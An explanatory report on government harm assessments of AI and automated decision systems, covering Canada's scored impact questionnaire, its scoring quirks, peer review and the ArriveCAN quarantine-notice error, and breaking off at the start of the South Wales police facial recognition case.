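# Government harm assessments of AI systems before deployment: methods, scope and limits

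## What a harm assessment is and where the idea came from

A harm assessment is a formal procedure for estimating, before an AI system is used or put on the market, what harm it may do and to whom. Governments use these assessments when a public body wants to use AI on the people it serves, for example to sort visa applications or pick out faces in a crowd, or when a company is about to release a powerful model and officials want to know beforehand what it can do. The organisation that uses a system is its deployer, and the one that builds or sells it is its provider. An assessment in the form of a structured document or questionnaire about an automated system is usually called an algorithmic impact assessment, or AIA.

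A harm assessment is different from an audit, though people often confuse the two. An audit, as the term is used here, examines a system already in use. In the best-known case, the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and colleagues tested commercial facial recognition products and found them least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) recounts that a year later the products in the original test were significantly less biased than rival products outside it. Audits can therefore lead to improvements, but these auditors had no access to the companies' design documents and no power to order a correction, and the products were already on sale. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) points out that audits also tend to be narrower, examining how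 a system functions and whether its description is accurate. A harm assessment also has to cover what happens to the people around the system.

A harm assessment also differs from a product safety certificate. A laboratory certifies a kettle by checking it against a written standard, and the result holds in any kitchen. There is no comparable standard for deciding whether a tax office should let software choose whom to investigate. That depends on the office, the taxpayers and how staff use the software's output.

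### From dams and highways to software

AI harm assessments are modelled on environmental impact statements. The U.S. *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* became law on 1 January 1970, and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), in *National Environmental Policy Act*, counts it as the first federal statute to use an "impact statement". Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam, the responsible official has to write a detailed statement. It covers the foreseeable effects, the unavoidable damage, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing), the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any federal resources the project would permanently commit. The agency consults other agencies with relevant expertise, asks the public for comments and publishes the statement.

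As of July 2025, later amendments cap most statements at 150 pages and give the agency two years to finish. They also say the agency need not commission new research unless it is essential to choosing among the alternatives and its cost and delay are reasonable. The section requiring the statement does not oblige the agency to choose the least damaging option.

The format spread to privacy, data protection, human rights and police surveillance technology. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) identifies two aims. The first is to make builders think about the effects of their work while changes are still easy to make, and the second is to leave a record that others can later use to hold the builders to account or write better policy. Selbst thinks the method suits cases where the effects are hard to measure, the people who could find out have little reason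 to, and the public has no other way of learning, and that AI is one of these cases.

In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, carried the idea over to software that public agencies use to make decisions. The proposal, by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, runs in this order:

1. The agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system".
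2. It discloses each system it has or plans to acquire, with the system's purpose, reach, rules of use and timetable.
3. It carries out a self-assessment, looking for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and works out how to deal with what it finds.
4. It proposes a plan for outside researchers to examine the system once it is running, for example within six months.
5. The public comments.
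6. People who believe the agency hid a system or assessed it badly can go to an oversight body or to court.
7. The agency repeats the exercise on a schedule, perhaps every two years.

For a new system, the first four steps come before the agency makes its final decision to use it. Much of the proposal deals with ways an agency could avoid an assessment. A definition in step 1 that is too narrow would leave out software that assigns children to schools, while one that is too broad would require an assessment of a spell-checker. A rule tied to purchases would miss gifts. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police, which made it less visible to the city council. The proposal also cites a failure of the environmental assessments it is modelled on. Residents of a historically Black neighbourhood in Corpus Christi, Texas, won a multi-million-dollar settlement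 because the environmental assessment of a highway had failed to foresee the harm that mattered most to them, which was that the road would segregate them further.

Adoption of algorithmic impact assessments was slow. In February 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* listed Canada's procedure as the only one known to be in force anywhere.

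### Three ways of finding out

When a tax office wants software to pick out returns for a manual check, for example, an assessor can ask questions on a form, bring people together to talk, or run a test.

In a questionnaire-based assessment, the official in charge of the project answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the software decides or only recommends, and whether the office can undo a mistake. Canada's federal departments use this method and add up the answers to get a score. A questionnaire is quick and makes projects comparable, but it includes only what the official already knows or makes the effort to find out.

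In a moderated discussion, a moderator takes a tax inspector, a lawyer, a programmer and perhaps an adviser to small businesses through the project. Somebody may ask what happens to a plumber whose refund stays frozen for four months while the tax office checks his return. The Dutch method for assessing effects on fundamental rights relies on such discussions. They can bring up problems that no form lists, though what they find depends heavily on who takes part.

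A test produces figures. The office can test the software on old returns or in a pilot, a limited trial on new returns before full use. British and American government testers do something similar when they examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, before release.

Readers need two technical terms to understand the results of such a test. Suppose the office uses 1,000 of last year's returns, which inspectors have already checked by hand, finding 100 wrong and 900 correct. The software gives each return a score from 0 to 100, and the office sets the decision threshold, the score at which the software flags a return. At a threshold of 70, it flags 60 of the wrong returns and 45 of the correct ones. The false positive rate is the share of people the system flags among those it should leave alone, which here is 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent.

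If the office lowers the threshold to 50, the software catches 85 of the wrong returns, but it also flags 180 correct ones, and the false positive rate rises to 20 per cent. The office finds 25 more wrong returns but also has to check 135 more taxpayers whose returns are correct. Whether that is worth it is a policy question.

An overall rate can also hide a bad result for one group. Suppose self-employed people filed 300 of the 900 correct returns and account for 30 of the 45 false alarms at the threshold of 70. Their false positive rate is then 10 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the other 600 taxpayers.

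### Harms and impacts

Metcalf and colleagues base their critique of AIAs on the difference between harms and impacts. A harm is something people suffer. An "impact" is the measurable stand-in that an assessment records so that institutions can compare it and act on it. In the plumber's case, the software's 10 per cent false positive rate is an impact, while the frozen refund and perhaps a missed rent payment are harms. *Assembling Accountability*, a longer study from Data & Society, the New York research institute where several of them worked, gives the example of a hiring program that makes more errors about women than about men. The unequal error rates are the impact, and losing the job unfairly is the harm.

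Environmental assessors have always worked with proxies for harm. They estimate how much a project will raise the level of a pollutant in a river, compared with what it would have been without the project. They don't measure the harms people care about, such as illness, inedible crops and the loss of a place to swim.

A measure can differ widely from the harm it stands for. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program to help staff decide which reports of child abuse call for a visit. It predicts whether a child will be reported again if the office sets the case aside, and whether the child will be placed in foster care if the office takes the case up. The writer Virginia Eubanks, whose work Metcalf and colleagues discuss, objected that both predictions concern what agencies and communities do, rather than maltreatment itself. The program can therefore miss a child in danger about whom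 the agencies hold few records, and it can carry the bias of past investigations into new ones.

Lower error rates would not prevent all harm, because a system can do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. Data & Society illustrates this with facial recognition. A wrong match can put an innocent person in jail, and a low false positive rate would make that less likely. But a system that never made a mistake could still frighten people away from a demonstration, and accuracy figures would not measure that harm.

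The only way to check whether an assessment caught the harms that matter is to assess again, and the second assessment would be open to the same doubt. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They see one solution, which is for people with different kinds of knowledge, including those affected, to reach agreement in front of a body that can order changes. That would be hard for a government department with a deadline, and none of the AIA proposals they looked at had managed it. Their argument still allows for measurement. Institutions need something they can count before they will act, so the practical task is to choose figures that closely reflect what people experience.

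### Too early or too late

The other standing difficulty is timing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British historian of science David Collingridge. While a technology is young, nobody knows what controls it needs, because its effects only show once people use it widely and arrange their lives around it. By then, companies and users have an interest in keeping things as they are. In Collingridge's example, engineers could easily have changed the design of the car in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Government software has the same problem on a smaller scale, because reversing the decision is expensive once an office has signed the contract and retrained its staff.

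Watkins and colleagues explain that an assessor working before deployment can draw on earlier uses elsewhere, laboratory measurements and the designers' records. Field observations, interviews with the people affected and real outcomes become available only after deployment. AI Now proposes holding the main review before the purchase, when the agency has the most freedom and the least evidence. This helps explain why AI Now also wants researchers to have access later. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests repeating the assessment at set points, such as a major redesign of the model, and compares this with the way health authorities monitor medical devices after approval. A pilot can provide some evidence from real use before the deployer commits to the system.

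The dilemma is harder to escape for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of success in controlling new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as through exhaust fumes, and in aviation, where engineers build in several layers of protection. Control has been less successful where the technology is diffuse and loosely defined, or where the danger depends on how people respond to it. By these criteria, the tax office has a fairly easy case, since it can count false alarms in advance. A general-purpose AI model is a hard case because millions of people will put it to uses its makers never thought of.

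Governments have used impact assessments in other fields for decades, but have often started them too late. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review from February 2021, draws on more than 110 documents about environmental, equality, health, regulatory and rural assessments, with a focus on Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden and Wales. A number of the studies it covers found problems with timing. British regulatory assessments from 2005 to 2007 often lacked a systematic comparison of options, which gave the researcher Claudio Radaelli the impression that most had begun after officials had chosen one. Another group of researchers found late starts in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and in 2020 the OECD reported that Dutch officials tended to fill in their template late, which left little room for alternatives. Some health assessments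 were not finished in time to inform the decision.

Even when officials carried out an assessment, it did not necessarily have much influence. One team sorted 31 regulatory assessments from the EU and Britain by how officials had used them, allowing more than one label for each. Thirteen had helped officials understand the problem, and 16 showed signs of having been done as a formality.

The reviewers urge caution about these findings because much of the literature is old and relies on a few cases, and because academics find it easier to criticise than to praise. Few studies recorded when the assessments took place, so the finding that they came late rests more on complaints than on measurement. Policymakers did often learn something from the assessments, even when the policy stayed the same. In the Scottish Government's ranking of the conditions for an effective assessment, senior commitment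 and a willingness to change course come ahead of timing.

### Six questions

What an assessment can achieve depends a good deal on who reviews it. Data & Society uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which one party has to explain its conduct and another can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. Nobody fills the second role when an agency is the only judge of its own assessment, and a regulator without the power to demand changes fills it only nominally.

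Readers can compare harm assessments by asking six questions: who assesses, when, on what evidence, whom they consult, who reads the result, and what can follow from it. These questions apply to both a Canadian questionnaire and a British test of a frontier model, and they worked for environmental assessments long before either existed. Data & Society describes the environmental assessment that followed when the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming in 2014.

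| Question | The Wyoming gas wells |
|---|---|
| Who assesses? | Environmental consultants whom the company hired |
| When? | Before the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency in charge of the land, decides on the permit |
| On what evidence? | Fieldwork on air, soil, water, wildlife and historic remains; the company's engineering plans; decades of research on gas drilling; comparison with a smaller project and with no project |
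| Whom do they consult? | The public, in an open comment period run by the Bureau |
| Who reads the result? | The Bureau, and anyone else who wants to |
| What can follow? | The Bureau can ask for changes, or delay or refuse the permit; in this case it granted it |

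## Canada's scored questionnaire for federal departments

Canada's algorithmic impact assessment is part of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal rule for federal departments rather than an act of Parliament. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for the civil service, issues the directive. Its staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, write and maintain the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the launch in March 2019, compulsory compliance for new systems from April 2020, and revisions in 2021, 2023 and June 2025.

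A department answers 106 questions about any project in which software would make or support decisions about people. The answers produce a score that puts the project in one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must provide. The person responsible is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, a senior civil servant.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* instructs departments to fill in the questionnaire twice, first at the start of the design phase, when the result can still change the plans, and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system as built. The department publishes the second version on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. It must then review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Completing the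 questionnaire twice eases the problem of assessing too early or too late, but both rounds normally take place before the system has affected anyone.

### Which systems need an assessment

AI Now had warned against definitions that are too narrow or too broad. Canada responded by defining the directive's scope by the type of decision rather than the technology. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a work permit and opening an investigation into someone's conduct.

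Software falls under the directive if it replaces or assists human judgement anywhere in the decision process, even when an officer makes the final decision. A program that summarises an applicant's file for the officer therefore needs an assessment, as does one that estimates the probability of fraud. Spam filters don't need one, and neither do programs that turn away applicants under 18 because the regulations set that age. The directive treats a pilot on real applicants as use, but not a trial on sample data.

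The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute, so the directive would not cover the tax office in the earlier example if it were Canadian. The directive covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. National security systems are exempt, though the Secretariat wants departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. The directive covers a system that a department developed or bought before April 2020 only if the department modifies it significantly.

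### How the score works

As of October 2025, 65 of the 106 questions concern risk. Each answer gets points for how much risk the Secretariat thinks it adds, and the total is the raw impact score.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged clients, the chance that people will exploit the system, legal authority |
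| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who developed it, who in the department answers for it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether anyone can explain its outputs, whether it goes on learning, its use of protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, privacy, income and the environment, how long they last and whether the department can reverse them |
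| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, measures against bias and error |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The department divides its score by 169 to get a percentage. A result of up to 25 per cent is Level I ("little to no impact"), 26 to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate impact), 51 to 75 per cent is Level III (high impact), and anything above that is Level IV (very high impact).

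Data can contribute slightly more to the total than impact. A hypothetical project with the full 52 points for impact, the full 8 for the type of decision and none for anything else would score 60, or 36 per cent, and land in Level II. No real project would look quite like that, because software with grave effects on people nearly always uses personal data. But the example shows that the percentage combines how badly a decision could hurt someone with how complicated the project is. The points are proxies for harm, and because they are added into a single total, a low score for a well-kept database can offset a high score for a harsh decision.

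The other 41 questions concern mitigation and are worth up to 75 points. Four of them, worth 10 points in total, ask whom the department consulted, at what stage, and what it did with the concerns people raised. The remaining 37, worth 65 points, cover data quality, privacy protection, and procedural fairness, which includes records of how the system reached a decision and a way for people to challenge it.

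The answers are based mostly on what the project team knows. The instructions recommend a team with several kinds of expertise and advise departments to be ready to provide documents on request. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), a form completed by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), describes software that sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada and can find applicants eligible. The form lists the respondent's name as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC" and job title as "N/A". The current questionnaire asks for the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible, so the public can at least find out who is in charge of the program.

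### What each level requires

The Secretariat circulated a draft of the latest revision in November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It set these requirements:

| Level | Peer review | Human involvement | Notice | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system can decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | In plain language, wherever people use the service | Assistant deputy minister |
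| II | At least one expert | As for Level I | As for Level I | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Must also direct people to a published explanation | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant |
| IV | At least two experts | As for Level III | As for Level III | Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, the department must explain to anyone it refuses a benefit or service how the system contributed to the refusal. It must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's standard study of how a measure affects people differently by sex, gender, age, disability, race and other characteristics.

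The draft is stricter for projects at the lowest levels than the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the 2023 text, Level I projects needed no notice, and neither Level I nor Level II projects needed specific approval. That text also let a department skip the expert review if it published the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The draft does not include this option.

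The decision to go ahead is made outside the department only for Level IV projects. For every other project, an official in the department that wants the software also approves it. Departments must involve lawyers from the concept stage and, for projects at Level II or above, experts. The draft does not require departments to consult affected people, such as benefit claimants or visa applicants, but a department earns mitigation points for doing so.

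### A difference of one point

Mitigation points can lower the level only if the department earns at least 80 per cent of those available. It then deducts 15 per cent from its raw impact score.

Suppose a department wants software to settle benefit claims, and the project has a raw score of 90 out of 169, or 53 per cent. This puts it at Level III, so an official has to make the final decision on every claim. If the department has 60 of the 75 mitigation points, or 80 per cent, the score falls to 76.5, which is 45 per cent, and the project drops to Level II. The software can then settle claims without an official, and an assistant deputy minister can approve it instead of the deputy head. If the department has only 59 points, the score stays at 90 and the project remains at Level III.

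One point on a form that the department fills in about itself can therefore determine whether a person reviews each claim before the department rules on it. The 60th mitigation point triggers the deduction, while the 59 points before it and the 15 after it have no effect. This matters for raw scores from 87 to 99, which the deduction lowers from Level III to Level II. The deduction also lowers scores from 44 to 49 to Level I, and scores from 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. The threshold moves whenever the Secretariat adds a mitigation question, but a single point will still determine whether the deduction applies as long as it is all or nothing.

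A high threshold has some merit because it stops departments from offsetting risk one small measure at a time, and the 15 per cent limit means that a project with the maximum raw score would still be at Level IV after the deduction. A sliding scale would have much the same effect, but would give a team with 59 points less reason to look for one more. The threshold also doesn't guarantee consultation, because data quality, fairness and privacy are together worth 65 points, so a department can qualify for the deduction without earning any points for consultation.

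The deduction also rests on safeguards that the team reports before launch, when nobody can know how well they will work. For example, a department can have an appeals procedure that hardly anyone manages to use. But adding the safeguards that the directive requires at a given level can lower that level only if the department completes a new assessment.

### When nobody knows the answer

When departments don't know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to "select the lowest score option".

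This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department that can't confirm a safeguard gets no credit for it. It has the opposite effect for the risk questions, where a low score means low risk. A department that doesn't know whether its software poses a certain risk scores as if the risk were small. In the benefits example, six points' worth of unanswered risk questions would lower the raw score from 90 to 84, just under 50 per cent, and the project would fall to Level II without any mitigation.

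Unknown answers must be common in the first round, when the team may not have chosen its data or supplier. The second round should correct many of them. But the rule gives a department no reason to find the answers, and a team that suspects an unwelcome one is better off not knowing. The reverse rule, to choose the highest score, would penalize unknown answers. It would also place many early projects in the upper levels until the answers were known, which the Secretariat presumably wanted to avoid. Since only the final version counts, the stricter rule could apply to that version alone.

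A low score also makes a wrong answer harder to catch, because the directive does not require peer review for Level I projects. One of them is a machine learning model for employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. It picks out old claims for which a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can work on active ones. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model lists a raw score of 30 and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I. That low score may well be right, but no outside expert had to check it. As a safeguard, officers will do the recalculation if a claimant inquires about the file, but this doesn't help people who are owed money and don't know it, because they have no reason to inquire.

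### Peer review

At least one expert must review any project rated Level II or higher. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, published in January 2025, says that reviewers should normally have at least five years' relevant experience. They may come from another government institution, a university, a civil society organisation or a private firm. Because few people know both machine learning and, say, human rights, the guide strongly recommends several reviewers at every level.

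The reviewer first checks the department's questionnaire answers against the project's documents to confirm the impact level. If they don't match, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancy, because the level determines all the other requirements. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy, security, the model itself and the arrangements for staff. The reviewer should have access to the model where possible but need not reproduce its results. The reviewer's report separates major problems, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. At Level IV, the experts must produce at least two independent reports.

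The guide suggests allowing one to three months. According to the guide, the review should happen early enough that the department can still fix what the reviewer finds, but late enough that there is a system to examine. These aims conflict for the reasons Collingridge gave, especially when a team is behind schedule.

The department chooses the reviewer and may also pay for the work. The guide lists payment and personal ties among the possible conflicts of interest. It recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's projects. The department then drafts a response, in which it can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The assistant deputy minister considers the review and the response before launch. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary if it can justify withholding the full text. The guide only encourages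 it to publish its response.

A reviewer therefore cannot veto a project, but can put an objection on record before the launch, where a journalist or lawyer may find it. For a Level II or III project, this is the only outside check that the directive guarantees. It is much better than none, particularly as a guard against wrong answers on the form.

### The published record

In early 2021, almost a year after compliance became compulsory, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that the *Globe and Mail* had found that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had not done an assessment that it should have. The Treasury Board replied that publication was up to the institutions and that more assessments would follow.

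More assessments followed slowly. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, Kaye (2024) counted 22 published assessments in August 2024. Nearly half concerned systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). Others came from Veterans Affairs, Transport Canada (for software that looks for dangerous air cargo) and the federal police (for a tool that helps classify images of child sexual abuse). The Open Government Portal has since added an assessment of a border program that lets people report remotely by smartphone, using facial recognition. In August 2025, IRCC published an assessment of facial recognition for passports, together with a peer review.

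An obvious explanation for Immigration's large share is that the department decides on enormous numbers of similar applications, and every decision affects someone's legal position. IRCC may also follow the directive more conscientiously than other departments do. The number of published assessments doesn't show whether this is true, because it leaves out systems that should have had an assessment but didn't.

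In November 2025 the government published its first register of federal AI systems, which came closer to providing the missing total. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. They noted how few assessments had been completed and saw a gap between the directive's formal requirements and the systems in the register. They also cite the Tracking Automated Government register at Western University in Ontario, which found public government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools. That is about a dozen, fewer than the 22 on the federal portal, so the two counts must differ in what they include.

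Dividing 22 by 409 does not give a compliance rate, because the two counts are 15 months apart and the directive also covers automated systems that use no AI, which would not belong in an AI register. Of the systems in the register, 44 per cent were still in development and did not yet need a published assessment. About 39 per cent, or roughly 160, were in use. Many of these do office work that affects nobody's rights, such as translating documents, transcribing meetings or searching legal databases.

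Eighty-six per cent of the registered systems are for government employees rather than the public. The directive can still apply to them, because it covers software that contributes to a decision about someone, and employees make those decisions. Das and colleagues describe an internal tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who handle employers' requests to hire foreign workers. The Secretariat's list of software that needs an assessment includes a very similar example, a program that summarises client information for an officer deciding on eligibility.

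A more troubling entry is the border agency's Fuzzy Search, a name-matching program that flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers check the matches, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is only a hint or automatically leads to extra screening. They also found no entry named Chinook, a tool that IRCC uses in processing visa, study permit and work permit applications and that lawyers and researchers have criticised for years. IRCC may have left it out or listed it under another name, where an applicant searching for Chinook wouldn't find it.

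Das and colleagues examine what departments wrote, not how the systems perform, and an entry with little detail doesn't prove that an office is careless. The government calls the register an early version. Officials assembled it from existing sources, including published assessments, answers to questions in Parliament and responses to requests for government records. Even so, the fields that Das and colleagues list include the developer, the users and the data sources, but not the impact level or whether the directive applies. If the register included those two fields, anyone could work out how many assessments are missing.

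Das and colleagues link the gap to what they describe as weak and decentralised federal oversight of AI, citing, among others, a 2025 article by Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber on the stalled Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Under the directive, each department decides for itself whether a system is in scope, completes the form and publishes the result. The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to impose any measure available under the Financial Administration Act on those who failed to comply, but the Board can act only if it learns of the failure.

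### ArriveCAN: an assessment and an error

During the COVID-19 pandemic, travellers to Canada had to submit their details and proof of vaccination through an app called ArriveCAN. People who were not fully vaccinated had to quarantine for 14 days. The app is a rare case in which readers can compare a published assessment with what later went wrong, because there was an official investigation.

The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021) for "ArriveCAN Proof of Vaccination Recognition" covered one function of the app, the automated reading of vaccination certificates. The agency completed the assessment in October 2021, and it appeared on the portal on 27 October. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC), the federal privacy watchdog, later quoted its reasoning. If the software failed to recognise a certificate, a border officer would inspect it by hand,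 so the effects would be brief and the officer could undo them. The assessment concluded that "the impacts of ArriveCAN outputs aren't necessarily significant and can be considered reversible", which contributed to a rating of Level II.

Eight months later, on 28 June 2022, the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) released version 3.0. The OPC's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) explains how it failed:

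1. A traveller with an Apple device selected the people on the trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it. In that case the app never calculated whether the traveller was exempt from quarantine, and the field kept its default value, "false".
2. At the border, the officer looked at the traveller's file in a separate program. It did not display that field and worked out the requirements for itself, correctly. The officer saw a vaccinated traveller and waved him through.
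3. The officer's program corrected the field in ArriveCAN only if the officer changed something in the file. Since everything looked right, there was nothing to change.
4. After the traveller had entered the country, ArriveCAN read "false" and automatically sent messages telling him to quarantine, with fines of up to $5,000 for those who didn't comply. The Public Health Agency received the same wrong value, and its staff could call people who failed to respond.

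About 10,200 people received these messages. The CBSA said it identified the fault on 14 July, more than two weeks after the release, and fixed it by 20 July. The Public Health Agency first wrote to those affected on 26 July. Their submissions made up 0.5 per cent of the total in that period, which the Commissioner accepted was too small a share for routine monitoring to detect. An assessor looking at that figure alone might have thought the app was working well, but the people affected had received a government order to stay at home, which they had to disregard on the word of a telephone agent, if they got through to one.

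The assessment had considered a failure that would send the traveller to an officer, but the actual failure happened after the officer had finished. The officers did their checks correctly, but the app's messages to these travellers didn't depend on the officers' decisions, and nobody had to approve them. An assessor could have discovered this by starting from the worst message the app could send and asking who had to approve it.

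A higher score might not have helped, because Level III requires a human to make the final decision, and the people who designed ArriveCAN's border process believed that was already happening. A bigger problem was that the assessment covered only the reading of certificates, while the fault lay in saving a form. The assessment's age also mattered. The CBSA counted 177 releases in the two and a half years after the first one, and at that average pace more than 40 would have come out between the assessment and the faulty version. The directive requires an update when functionality changes, but a team that releases software every week or so is unlikely to answer 100 questions each time. A rule about which changes require an update would be more realistic, and any change that could affect an order to quarantine would surely qualify.

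The CBSA had run over 1,800 test cases on the new version and another 2,700 to check that existing functions still worked, and it argued in its defence that no one can find every error in advance. The Commissioner agreed that perfection was not the standard. But saving a form on a phone and returning to it is not unusual, and the app was more than two years old by then. Since at least April 2022, the agency had also offered a form on its contact page for vaccinated people who had wrongly received quarantine notices, so it had already thought of the risk.

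In May 2023 the Commissioner found that the CBSA had broken the Privacy Act, which requires institutions to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use in decisions is accurate. The Commissioner found that the agency had not tested rigorously enough for the errors that would hurt people most, had not ensured that a human actually made the adverse decisions, and had been too slow to correct the mistake. The report recommended that no adverse consequence should follow unless an identifiable official takes a deliberate step, such as selecting an option on the screen. This recommendation is more exact than the directive's rule that a human must make the final decision, and following it would have stopped the messages.

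The inquiry began with a complaint under the Privacy Act. The CBSA disagreed with the Commissioner's finding and at first refused to correct the false records it still held. On 30 May 2023, the day the report went to Parliament, it told the Commissioner that it had corrected them. The published assessment gave the Commissioner a record of what officials had expected, which is one of the two purposes Selbst sees in such documents, but it had not led officials to find the weak point.

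### The Secretariat's reply

Two Secretariat officials, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, told Kaye in March 2024 that the procedure was a work in progress. Deshaies acknowledged that the published assessments varied in quality but said they had improved over five years. In the early days, IT departments often did the assessments, and people trained in computing may not recognise a legal or human rights problem. The two officials said assessments get better when lawyers and subject specialists join the programmers, and Hall gave IRCC as an example. The Secretariat's staff hold optional monthly online meetings where departments can ask questions and get comments on their drafts.

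This comes from the people who run the system, and no independent study in the record so far confirms that quality has risen. The revisions are easier to check. In 2022 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted more than 30 groups, and in April 2023 it broadened the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, explanations and peer review. It also added questions to the questionnaire about the reasons for automating and the effects on people with disabilities. The Secretariat had identified several of the weaknesses itself, and its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

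The 2025 revision addressed some of the critics' findings. The draft required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and staff decisions to overrule the system, and to use these records to correct problems. If this rule had applied to ArriveCAN, the CBSA would have had a reason to study the calls from vaccinated travellers sooner. The draft also required departments to send the Secretariat a summary before launch explaining how the system is fair, effective and in line with the directive. The Secretariat would monitor how departments carry out the policy, recommend action and publish an annual overview. It would finally have a list to compare with the register, at least for the departments that report. The all-or-nothing deduction and the instruction on unknown answers remained unchanged in the questionnaire after the revision.

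The strongest evidence that the assessments are useful is that several lawyers outside the government use them to learn how IRCC handles their clients' applications. One of them is William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the process. Kaye writes that the assessments are the main public source of information about these IRCC systems. Tao and others had asked for the Gender-based Analysis Plus reports that accompany the assessments, with little success. IRCC then published one with its assessment of a tool that sorts applications to Canada's international youth work program. The lawyers learned from it that an applicant's travel history, country of origin and any request for a medical examination affect how the tool categorises the application.

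## Police facial recognition in South Wales: a court examines the assessments

In Canada, the only guaranteed outside check on most assessments is by an expert the department picks. In Britain, someone affected by a public body's decision can also ask a judge whether the body acted lawfully (judicial review). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, did so in 2018, supported by the campaign group Liberty, after the police had twice used facial recognition on crowds he was in. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal examined the force's harm assessments in detail.

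### From a face in the crowd to a police stop

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events. The force called this a trial, but it used real crowds and made real arrests. The software, NeoFace Watch, came from the Japanese company NEC. It worked like this:

1. Officers drew up a watchlist for the occasion, mainly from photographs of people in custody, and the software turned each face into a set of numbers.
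2. Cameras on a police van or a pole filmed everyone who came within range. The software picked out the faces and converted them in the same way.
3. It compared each passer-by with the faces on the watchlist and gave each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score passed the threshold, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether they showed the same person.
5. If the officer thought they did, colleagues nearby could stop the person, and search or arrest them if the law allowed it.

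When a face matched no one on the watchlist, the software deleted its data immediately. The watchlists normally held 400 to 800 people, and the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces in all.

The system raised ten alerts in Queen Street, Cardiff, on 21 December 2017. Eight were correct and two led to arrests. The following March, outside a defence exhibition where Bridges was protesting, it correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before, and the police took no further action. No alert concerned Bridges. The force couldn't check whether the cameras had captured his image, but accepted that they had so that the case could go ahead.

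### Two self-assessments

British law required the force to consider two kinds of harm in advance. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must cover the risks and the measures for dealing with them. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. This duty grew out of the 1999 inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. Public bodies often record how they have met the duty in an equality impact assessment.

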